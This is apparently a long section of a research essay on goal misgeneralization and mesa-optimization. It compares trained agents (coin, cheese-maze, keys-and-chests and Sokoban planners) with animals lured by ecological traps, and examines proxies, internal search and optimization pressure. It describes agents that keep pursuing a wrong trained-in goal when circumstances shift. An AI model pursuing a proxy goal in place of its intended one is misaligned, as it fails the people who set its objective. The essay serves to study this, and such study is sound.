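Shah and colleagues found agents pursuing a wrong goal in a 14-by-14 grid with apples, shields and monsters. An apple earned the agent 1 point, and an unprotected collision with a monster lost it 1. A shield earned nothing, but it destroyed the next monster that touched the agent carrying it. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so it made sense to gather shields throughout. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they gathered fewer apples than they could have.

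Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had met situations without monsters. Once the monsters had gone, these agents picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random. The short-episode agents picked up shields more often than that but did not always choose them, so a goal can misgeneralize by degrees. The short-episode agents created the new situation themselves by running for long enough to destroy the monsters, without anyone altering the test environment.

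### A short rule for collecting keys

Neither group tested its networks for search, although Langosco and colleagues write that "goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization" and Shah and colleagues write that it "can occur without explicit search as well". Langosco and colleagues examined which parts of an image affected the critic's estimate, but this doesn't show how the actor chooses. They also state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. Both groups' experiments show that agents pursue wrong goals, but the two statements about search rest on the definition and on general arguments.

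Barnett made one such argument in 2019, before anyone had run the experiment. An agent could collect keys by a short rule: go towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise follow the wall. This agent would behave much like one that searches for ways to get more keys. It would open chests it happened to pass, and it would keep collecting keys when they were plentiful. Barnett thought a small feedforward network, which passes information from input to output once, could carry out this rule. The network would select only at the end, when it takes the action with the highest output.

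The rule shows that key-collecting is poor evidence for search, but it doesn't show that training produces the rule, because a network that plans a route to the nearest key would behave the same way. Barnett also allowed that reaching a visible key might take a very shallow search, though not necessarily an explicit one. Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, was unsure whether key-collecting would be enough evidence of a mesa-optimizer if the agent's policy was too simple, and warned that a misaligned agent is not automatically a mesa-optimizer.

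A commenter asked Barnett for a realistic case in which a system without internal search would fail dangerously. Barnett conceded that the post had not adequately argued this point, and put the chance of writing up detailed examples later at about 50 per cent. Barnett relied instead on the argument about humans described earlier.

The online post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* gives a reason to doubt that agents pursue wrong goals without internal search, by asking why a network would memorize highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. The keys-and-chests example suggests an answer for simple cases. Finding keys is part of the trained task, and the same skill serves the wrong goal. This doesn't explain how a system without search could acquire a skill that was useless in training, and a really dangerous failure might require such a skill.

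### Agents that learned to plan

An agent without a built-in planner can still plan, as experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban show. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent called the DRC, whose network runs through the same layers several times before each move. It played Sokoban well and solved more levels when it had extra computing time, as one would expect of a planner.

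In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity at each square of the board whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive passes through the network, and sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

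A probe can pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. The agent then solved the level by the longer walking route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of the three layers they edited, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for edits of similar size in random directions. Edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

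These edits are strong evidence that the internal plan affects what the agent does over a whole episode. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker in this study, because it comes mostly from examples in which a route changed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provide more of the mechanism. They found that another DRC network stores its plan in what they call path channels, grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number at a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops as follows:

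1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as possible beginnings and ends of a path.
2. Its weights extend each path by a square or so at a time, in both directions.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these claims by interfering with the network. When they stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. When they cut the connections through which a downward path and a rightward path suppress each other, both paths stayed active.

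The researchers conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ from the training reward, though they call the difference benign. Each move costs 0.1 points in training, but the path channels do not record path length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths only because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one. It is debatable whether the strength of a path counts as an explicitly represented objective, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires. But the network does develop alternatives and select between them before it acts, which is close to what internal search means here.

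The agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses reward with every step. The paper's evidence suggests that the circling gives the network time to finish its plan. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily have thought it as mindless as the digger wasp's repeated inspections.

This doesn't show that the agents in the coin and key experiments plan. Sokoban strongly rewards looking ahead, and the DRC's repeated passes suit it to planning, whereas Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks on easier tasks. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more conventional network, so a feedforward design doesn't rule out planning. They leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

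### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at one of the networks that misgeneralized, a feedforward maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. In many of the other mazes, it headed for the corner.

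Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. An agent that compared the lengths of whole routes should respond to the number of steps, since cheese that is close in a straight line may be many steps away. Sensitivity to straight-line distance looks more like a response to a nearby cue. This evidence is only suggestive, because a crude search could use straight-line distance to estimate path length.

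Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels, about halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. They could often draw the agent to a new place by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing the number, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

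These experiments show that the network represents the location of a target and that this representation helps determine where the agent goes, so the network has something like a goal in the structural sense from the previous section. The experiments do not show how the representation leads to a move. The network might compare routes, or it might have learned which way to turn when the cheese is in a certain place. In the second case, it would have an internal goal without search, a combination no one has yet shown in a trapped animal. Distinguishing the two would take the kind of test that revealed the plans in Sokoban.

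### An agent too small to search

One can avoid the problem of looking inside a large network by making the agent so small that everything in it is visible. Take an agent that makes one choice, to go left or right, using two inputs. One input is a constant that is always 1. The other comes from a coin detector, which gives +1 for a coin on the right and −1 for a coin on the left, and is correct 80 per cent of the time. The agent multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

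z = w₀ + w₁d,

where d is the detector's reading. It goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is above one half whenever z is positive. Both weights start at zero, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin.

In training, the coin is always on the right. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average value of its input. The constant's average is 1, and the detector's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so the weights are now in the ratio 1 to 0.6.

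If the coin is now on the left, the detector usually gives −1, and z is proportional to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is positive, so the agent tends to go right. When the detector wrongly gives +1, the agent tends to go right even more strongly.

The table shows what happens as training continues with the coin still on the right. The amount of training is the step size times the number of steps, and the figures assume many small steps.

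| Amount of training | Constant's weight | Detector's weight | Ratio | Chance of going right when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 100 | 4.25 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 6.66 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 99.8% |

The constant favours the right answer in every episode, so its weight keeps growing. A larger detector weight helps when the reading is correct and hurts when it is wrong. Correct readings are four times as common, so the detector's weight rises at first. But soon the agent almost always goes right after a correct reading, so those episodes have little more effect. The two effects eventually balance at a detector weight of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which becomes negligible as the constant's weight continues to grow.

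Brown and Young saw a similar effect in their much larger networks. If an agent already valued one feature of its goal object from an earlier stage of training, it learned to value the other feature much less than it otherwise would have. They compare this to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. They could also predict the agents' choices fairly well by simulating how a few adjustable quantities would change during training, a method partly inspired by psychologists' models of associative learning in animals. A simple description may be enough to predict a network's choices, but this doesn't prove that the network itself works so simply.

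The small agent's behaviour depends on its detector and its training. With a perfect detector, the two weights would stay equal and the agent would choose at random when the coin was on the left. If the detector's signal were twice as strong, the agent would at first go towards the coin and would turn to the right only after longer training. The agent eventually learns to follow the detector only if the coin is on the left in more than 20 per cent of the training episodes. For a detector that is correct 99 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1 per cent. This may partly explain why so few random levels were enough in CoinRun, where the coin is probably easy for a network to detect.

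To choose between going right and going left, the agent only computes a sum and turns it into a probability. This isn't search, because the agent doesn't predict where either move leads or rate the result against an objective. If choosing the strongest output counted as search, ordinary image classifiers would count as optimizers too.

The failure also meets Shah and colleagues' requirement, because the agent could have done the right thing with two different weights. If the constant's weight were zero and the detector's were large and positive, the agent would go to the correct side about 80 per cent of the time. But the agent shows very little competence, since it makes a single choice. "Always go right" describes it as well as any goal does, and it might count as a device under the calculation from the previous section.

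A small change gives the agent a target whose position varies. Its two inputs now detect which side has something yellow, with 95 per cent accuracy, and which side has a diagonal line, with 80 per cent accuracy. The agent is trained to reach a yellow line that appears equally often on the left and on the right. The first step now sets the weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6. If the agent then has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it tends to go to the gem, whichever side the gem is on. With the two accuracies reversed, it would tend to go to the line. These accuracies are invented, but they show how the same simple learning could produce a preference for colour in one experiment and for shape in another. This agent has no more capacity for search than the previous one, yet it follows the wrong target from place to place, much as a beetle would follow anything brown.

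## Is evolution shaping a reflex enough like training a network?

The small agent that follows anything yellow behaves much like a beetle that follows anything brown, but the two behaviours arose differently. Gradient descent adjusted the agent's weights directly, using a reward its designer had written. The beetle inherited its response from ancestors that happened to leave offspring. Premise 2 is that natural selection shaped the animal's behaviour for its effect on fitness, and premise 4 uses a machine-learning term for the result. Both premises depend on how closely selection resembles training.

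Writers on AI have long compared evolution to training a network, usually with humans as the example. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still illustrates mesa-optimizers with our taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition but now makes us overweight. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect their own analogy with evolution to "live up to intense scrutiny". Most of the later objections are also about humans, so how well they apply to a mayfly is a separate question.

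### Animals and agents side by side

| Case | What does the shaping | What it shapes | Proxy | Shift | Did a researcher design the shift? | Did these studies look inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfly on asphalt | Natural selection | Genes that affect where she lays | Strongly polarized light | Roads near water | No | No |
| Jewel beetle on a bottle | Natural selection | Genes that affect what he mounts | Large, shiny brown surface | Discarded bottles | No | No |
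| Turtle hatchling | Natural selection | Genes that affect its first crawl | Brighter horizon | Beachfront lamps | No | No |
| Gull with a giant egg | Natural selection | Genes that affect egg retrieval | Size | Model eggs | Yes | No |
| Coin agent | Gradient descent | Network weights | Moving right | Coin in random places | Yes | In part |
| Cheese agent | Gradient descent | Network weights | Top-right corner | Cheese moved | Yes | In part |
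| Keys-and-chests agent | Gradient descent | Network weights | Keys | More keys than chests | Yes | No |
| Two-weight agent | Gradient descent | Two weights | A constant input | Coin on the left | Yes | Completely |

The proxy entries are partly interpretation, even for the agents. The coin agent's proxy seems more accurately described as "moving right", because the agent ran through the end wall and kept going when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes it as going to the coin's original location. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the other well-known agent as having learned to collect keys as well as open chests, which is fair because the agent gained a goal without losing the intended one.

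The last two columns show a gap in the evidence. Researchers looked inside only where they had designed the shift, so the evidence on accidental shifts comes from behaviour alone.

### Which errors does selection leave in place?

Premise 2 is hard to test on a mayfly because nobody watched her response evolve, but researchers can watch selection act on an insect that breeds quickly. Male red flour beetles often mount other males, and Sales, Trent and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether this helps them compete or is a failure to recognize females. In *Experimental evolution with an insect model*, they describe six populations of 100 adults per generation. Three had 90 males and 10 females, so a male that spent time mounting other males risked leaving no offspring. The other three had 10 males and 90 females, so almost any adult a male mounted would be female.

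After 82 and 106 generations, the researchers put single males into a dish with one male and one female, both tethered, and watched for 15 minutes. Males from the populations with few females mounted the female first in 71 per cent of trials. Males from the populations with many females did so in 51 per cent, which is close to chance. Both groups mounted about equally often, 4.3 and 4.4 times per trial.

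So selection can change how accurately a male beetle chooses what to mount, as premise 2 requires. The experiment had no ancestral group, so the researchers could not tell whether accuracy had risen in one set of populations, fallen in the other, or both. They also cite an earlier experiment in which breeding from the males that mounted other males most often raised the share of male-male mounts from about 30 to about 40 per cent in three generations. Selective breeding can evidently change such a response quickly, which was the assumption in the earlier discussion of mayflies and polarized light.

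But after about a hundred generations of strong selection, 29 per cent of first mounts were still on the male. Sales and colleagues suggest that flour beetles may struggle to tell each other's sex while burrowing through flour, and that a choosier male might miss females. Engel, Männer and colleagues (2015) studied the same kind of behaviour in burying beetles using acceptance threshold theory, which concerns how strict an animal should be when it can't recognize others perfectly. Johnson and colleagues (2013) give the example of people, who sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which is harmless, but rarely mistake a snake for a stick, which can be deadly. If one kind of error does much more harm than the other, selection can favour an animal that often makes the less harmful one.

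Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on uncertain evidence, makes it possible to calculate how often. Suppose that a male beetle meets 100 objects, of which 10 are females. Each object produces a signal in his nervous system. Its strength averages 2 for females and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. He mounts whenever the strength is above a threshold t. Missing a female costs him 20 units of fitness and mounting the wrong object costs him 1. His expected cost is

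10 × 20 × Φ(t − 2) + 90 × 1 × (1 − Φ(t)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The cost is lowest at t = 1 + ½ ln(90/200), or about 0.60.

| Response | Females missed | Wrong mounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (t = 0) | 0.2 | 45 | 50 |
| Best threshold (t = 0.60) | 0.8 | 25 | 41 |
| Strict (t = 1.5) | 3.1 | 6 | 68 |
| Best threshold with sharper senses (females average 3) | 0.4 | 10 | 18 |

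With the best threshold, nearly three quarters of the male's mounts are mistakes. A strict male makes far fewer mistakes but does worse, because he misses more females. Sharper senses would save about 23 units for every 100 objects, but selection will favour them only if growing and using them takes less than that.

If bottles with an average signal of 3 are added, the male with the best threshold mounts 99 per cent of them. If he raised his threshold enough to refuse half the bottles, he would miss 84 per cent of the females. He could instead use a scent check that screened out bottles and nothing else, but he would lose 5 units per 100 objects. If he loses 20 units for each bottle he mounts, the check is worth having only when more than about one object in 400 is a bottle. When bottles are rarer, selection would leave the response unchanged, even though he mounts almost every bottle he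 meets.

The losses and signal strengths are invented, but the calculation shows that a wrong mount is not always evidence of a misgeneralized goal. The 25 wrong mounts in the original surroundings are part of the best response available there, and a network that made such errors in training would just have an imperfect score. The bottles are different because they were absent while selection was setting the threshold, and because each one causes a much larger loss than an ordinary mistake. A new error therefore supports the argument only if it causes losses beyond those from the errors selection had already left in place. A mayfly that lays thousands of eggs on asphalt clearly meets this condition. The jewel beetle may also meet it, but no one has measured how much he loses by mounting a bottle.

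The reed warbler that raises a cuckoo is a weaker case. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* points out that a warbler with too strict a rule for recognizing eggs will throw out some of its own, and uses a simple model to find the error rate at which accepting and rejecting odd eggs work equally well. Suppose cuckoos lay in one nest in 20, and rejecting the cuckoo's egg saves three of the warbler's own. Rejection is then better only if warblers in cuckoo-free nests throw out an average of fewer than 0.16 of their own eggs per nest. If they make more mistakes than that, accepting every egg is the better policy, even though it means sometimes raising a cuckoo.

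More elaborate models distinguish caution from accuracy. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, an animal's bias towards responding depends on the difference between the harms done by the two errors, while its investment in telling things apart depends on their sum. This may explain why the two groups of flour beetles mounted equally often but not equally accurately. Where females were scarce, missing one was a serious loss and wrong mounts were a constant risk, so the combined harm strongly favoured accuracy. Accuracy mattered less where females were plentiful, because neither error did much harm.

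In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues found many biological settings in which the standard theory's usual results fail, including some where prey should respond less to a warning sign when predators are more common. Another limitation is that the beetle in the calculation has only two options. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) adds a third, so that an animal can approach, avoid or ignore something new, to predict which animals will fall into traps and how badly.

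A single cue is often enough in stable surroundings. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* describes what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a detection system, which links one signal to one response. Cockroaches, for example, escape from toads by detecting the gust of air from the striking head. Such systems work well where the cue reliably accompanies what matters to the animal. Under the same condition, α is close to zero, so there is little selection for using a second cue that would later protect the animal from a trap.

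### Does selection aim at fitness?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala objects to the idea that evolution optimizes for fitness. Sotala imagines breeding moths for pale wings, where one gene has a light and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. The light version rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of the gene pool. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original light copies leave an average of 45 copies each and the dark ones 32.5.

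Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale wings, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that four definitions of fitness can each be understood as a measure of how intense selection is, and that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

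Sotala adds that the traits under selection keep changing. Dark wings hid peppered moths best while soot blackened English cities, but pale wings did before and afterwards. Selection can even reduce average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk gains by shading its neighbours, but once its neighbours grow trunks too, they all have less energy left for fruit. A programmer who trains an image classifier, by contrast, keeps the same criterion. Sotala therefore expects AI systems to be more likely than evolved minds to do what they were selected for.

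If this objection applies to the mayfly, it also applies to the cheese agent. Selection favoured females that laid eggs where polarized light was strong, and the mayfly still does this. On this view, nothing is wrong with her behaviour. Training likewise reinforced the agent's moves towards the top-right corner, and it still goes there. If the mayfly's goal has not misgeneralized, neither has the agent's, and goal misgeneralization would lose one of its standard examples.

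With the agent, we can avoid this result by comparing its behaviour with the reward, which it gets for reaching the cheese wherever it is. We need a similar standard for the mayfly, but it doesn't have to be fitness in general. Her response presumably spread because it put eggs in water, where they could hatch, so we can check whether it still does. On asphalt it doesn't. Premise 2 should therefore be a claim about why the response spread, not about what evolution was aiming at. This standard is less exact than a reward function, which someone wrote down and can calculate for any new maze. But it has been much more stable than the best colour for a moth's wings, since mayfly eggs have presumably always needed water.

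*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but accepts that one can treat it as something like a loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Gradient descent has no goals either, so this isn't a difference between the two.

### Learning between the genes and the behaviour

Another objection is that selection shaped each person's preferences only indirectly, by producing a brain that learns and circuits that make some experiences rewarding. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it learns to want more. On this view, training a network should be compared to a human lifetime, and eating ice cream is part of the training rather than a test in new surroundings.

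The AI researcher Quintin Pope, a prominent defender of this view, concludes that we should not use evolution as evidence about AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because we could dismiss any case once we understood its mechanism and saw that it did not apply directly to AI. That is a fair reply to Pope's sweeping conclusion, but it doesn't address the point about two levels of learning.

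Steve Byrnes develops that point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that programmers write to train a game-playing agent, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent. Evolution has no place in this comparison, because engineers do its job. Byrnes is criticizing a prediction with three parts:

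1. An automatic outer process will search for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer process will do most of the design work.
3. The inner algorithm will be intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer process.

Human learning within a lifetime does not fit the third part, because people keep learning while they solve a problem. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably work similarly.

An innate reflex fits all three parts better, if we replace "intelligent" with "able to produce the response". Selection is the outer process, and it alone shaped the reflex. A hatchling leaving its nest for the first time can crawl towards the light without any further selection, and it has had no chance to learn from reward, so there is no second level of learning at which its crawl could count as correct. The objection that works for ice cream is therefore much weaker here.

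Byrnes also says that automatic design suits algorithms that take little computation to run, so that the outer process can test them many times, and that are too complicated for people to write by hand. Byrnes's example is an image classifier. A detector for polarized light or a bright horizon is much closer to an image classifier than to a human brain, though it may be simple enough for an engineer to build.

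However, "selection sets the response itself" is only roughly true. Genes affect how cells grow and connect, rather than storing a response as weights store a network's behaviour, so one mutation might change a mayfly's eyes, flight and choice of where to lay her eggs. Selection can favour only the variants that mutation and development produce, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score. An animal may therefore stay in a trap because no better variant has appeared, while a network that received the same evidence might change within a few steps. The persistence of a trap over generations is therefore weak evidence of how long a network would keep a bad proxy if training continued.

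How the proxy arose is easier to compare. The difference between genes and weights may affect which proxy emerges, but α was close to zero for both the mayfly and the cheese agent, so neither evolution nor training provided much evidence against the proxy.

Selection also acts on populations, while gradient descent usually adjusts one network at a time. Some mayflies may be less attracted to roads than others, so "the mayfly's goal" means the typical response in a varied group. Chance can also make a gene more or less common regardless of its effects, which is a good reason to evolve several separate populations under the same conditions, as Sales and colleagues did. AI researchers train several networks from different random starting points for a similar reason.

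The reply also works only if the response is innate, and an insect's mating behaviour can depend on its experience. Sales and colleagues cite an experiment in which male flour beetles that had lived alone mounted other males 4.5 times in 15 minutes, compared with 2.5 times for males that had lived with females and 1.5 times for those that had lived with other males. No one has ruled out an effect of experience in the jewel beetle, so the hatchling and the mayfly are safer examples.

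### What the animals and the agents each add

Near Budapest, the cue led female mayflies to lay their eggs on a road that was not built to test insects. A critic therefore can't say that researchers arranged the failure, as a critic might suspect when they build an agent, a maze and a misplaced piece of cheese. Selection also acted on the mayflies' ancestors for a very long time without preparing mayflies for asphalt, which shows that long optimization does not remove a proxy if the surroundings never reveal its weakness.

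The consequences of failure also differ. A mayfly that lays on the road loses thousands of eggs, whatever an observer thinks her goal was, while a coin agent that runs past the coin misses a reward that exists only because someone chose it.

Trained agents supply much of the evidence missing from the animal cases. Their designers know the reward exactly, without having to infer it from an unrecorded history, and can repeat the training with one thing changed. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents in 190 ways, some with a second object as a distraction. They found that preferences from the first stage of training could survive the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent preferred in the end. No one can repeat the evolution of mayflies with lakes coming before streams.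 Sales and colleagues could repeat an animal's evolution only six times, at about a month per generation, and their team maintained the populations for more than ten years.

A similar experiment could fill part of the gap in the table. Researchers could breed flour beetles for many generations in containers where an artificial scent always marked the females, then put the scent on something else. They would know the proxy, the criterion and the moment of the shift, and could compare several populations. They would still have designed the shift. But they could look for the response in the beetles' nervous systems and test whether any search guides it.

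## Does stronger optimization change how often goals misgeneralize?

Mayflies presumably preferred strongly polarized light long before anyone laid asphalt beside a stream. Whether their goal was already misgeneralizing then depends on what we count. There was already a mismatch, meaning that the proxy and the base objective favoured different behaviour in some possible situation. But mayflies rarely met such a situation, so there was hardly any exposure, and the error rate, or the share of single choices that went wrong, was presumably low.

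Ecologists separate similar quantities. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) modelled populations spread over linked patches of habitat. The model distinguished the probability that an animal encounters a trap, the likelihood that it then chooses the trap, and the loss of fitness that follows. Traps did the most damage when they were common and attractive and greatly reduced fitness.

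According to the opening thesis, optimization strength affects how severe the consequences of goal misgeneralization are, but not whether it occurs. The second claim is most plausible if "occurs" refers to the mismatch, doubtful if it refers to exposure, and false if it refers to the error rate.

### How training affects the mismatch

A mismatch between a proxy and the true goal arises while training or natural selection is shaping a system. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves when training can leave such a mismatch in place. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the proxy and the true goal favour different behaviour in a fraction α of the training mazes. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as possible in the other mazes and loses at most 1 in each maze where they favour different behaviour, so its average reward is at most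 α below the best possible.

Training rarely finds the best agent. If it can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the one that pursues the proxy. For example, if 1 per cent of mazes separate the goals and training can stop 2 per cent short of the best average, it may stop at an agent that ignores the cheese. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its moves. A reflex agent and a planner that behave alike in training earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for correcting only one of them.

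The same paper reports experiments with three maze tasks, in which the share of mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Under standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, agents in two of the tasks pursued the proxy unless that share was about 10 per cent. In the third task, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

The researchers compared this with methods based on regret, which is the gap between what an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so regret-based training shows it such mazes more often than chance would. Every version of this method produced agents that looked for the cheese, even when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1 per cent of the original mazes.

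In theory, the method works for any mixture of mazes. An agent that can see the whole maze could act perfectly in every one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent that comes within ε of this loses at most ε on average, whichever mazes it meets later. The strongest version of the method came close to this theoretical result and worked at every nonzero share the researchers tried, but it needed a program to calculate the best possible reward for each maze. Without that program, it had to estimate regret from the agent's past results, and it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task.

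So the training method can greatly change how often agents learn the wrong goal. But this differs from optimization strength, because the extra search happens during training, in a separate procedure that looks for revealing mazes. All the agents also had the same kind of network, so the results don't show whether a larger network would pursue the proxy more or less often.

Search might still affect the mismatch indirectly by allowing a better proxy, although it wouldn't guarantee one. A reflex can respond only to something the animal detects at the time, such as polarized light, but an animal that predicts outcomes could in principle aim at something closer to fitness, such as eggs that hatch.

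### Proxies under pressure

The mayflies' proxy failed because their surroundings changed. People did not build roads to attract mayflies, and laying eggs on asphalt does not make it polarize light more strongly. A proxy can also fail because something optimizes for it. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for dead ones, and later for their tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some people bred rats for the money.

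*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the same process occurs in ecology, the brain and human institutions. In its terms, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. Pressure on the proxy arises when agents gain or lose something according to the proxy and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal. The agents need not intend to cheat, because random variation and selection will eventually produce such ways.

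Their ecological examples include fish and birds whose females prefer red or orange males. The colour usually comes from pigments that are thought to indicate a male's quality. But some male fish make other pigments, which may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. In the brain, dopamine signals help determine how much an action seems worth. Addictive drugs interfere with these signals, so the brain overvalues taking the drug. In business, one company paid typists for each keystroke, which apparently led some to tap the same key throughout their lunch hour.

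John and colleagues recognize that proxies can fail without optimization pressure. A proxy reflects only the limited range of environments in which it formed, so even random change can stop it from tracking the goal. They argue that pressure makes this more likely because it steers the system towards situations where the proxy fails. The cuckoo chick's begging call evolved under such pressure, since chicks that got more food were more likely to survive.

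A commentary published with the article points out that heuristics, or simple decision rules, also rely on proxies, but feedback does not cause them to fail. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. This can work well partly because memory has no goal that conflicts with judging well. In Hanoi, by contrast, the residents wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats.

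The jewel beetle's response to shiny brown surfaces resembles a heuristic in that a bottle has no goal that conflicts with the beetle's. The response still fails when bottles are present, so a lack of feedback protects a proxy from being exploited but not from changes in the environment.

Another commentary argues that two of the ecological examples are not failures. One is runaway sexual selection, in which females prefer a trait such as a large tail because their sons will inherit it and attract mates, even if it no longer signals health. The other is the race among newborn marsupials to reach their mother's teats. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues regard speed as a proxy for the infant's quality, and suggest that a weak infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier one.

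The commentary gives warning colours as a better example. Some harmless animals have the bright colours of poisonous ones, so the colours can mislead predators about danger. Predators mostly still avoid animals with these colours, because mistaking a poisonous animal for a harmless one can be extremely harmful. As with the male beetle's mounting threshold in the previous section, a proxy can often mislead an animal and still be worth using. Frequent errors therefore don't prove that pressure has broken a proxy.

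### The effect of comparing more options

An animal that searches also selects by a proxy, but the objects it chooses among need not change in response. More search can still raise its error rate. Suppose 5 per cent of the objects an animal meets are lures, and every lure gives off a stronger cue than any genuine object. An animal that accepts the first object it meets is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If it instead compares n objects and takes the one with the strongest cue, it is wrong whenever at least one of them is a lure, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

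| Objects compared per choice | Chance that a choice is wrong | Choices made from 60 objects | Expected number of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 12 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 64% | 3 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |

The mismatch and the share of lures are the same in every row, but the error rate rises from 5 to 95 per cent. This refutes the thesis if "occurrence" refers to single choices. However, the total number of wrong choices falls, because an animal that compares more objects makes fewer choices. The error rate matters more for a female mayfly, which may lose nearly all her eggs through one bad choice, but the total may matter as much for a male beetle that can try to mate many times.

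The result also depends on how strong the lures' cues are. If lures and genuine objects have the same range of cues, the error rate stays at 5 per cent however many objects the animal compares. If every lure has a weaker cue than any genuine object, an animal that compares 20 objects chooses a lure only if all 20 are lures, which will almost never happen. More comparison therefore increases errors when the lures are supernormal stimuli, as asphalt often is for insects that seek water, and reduces them when the lures are poor imitations.

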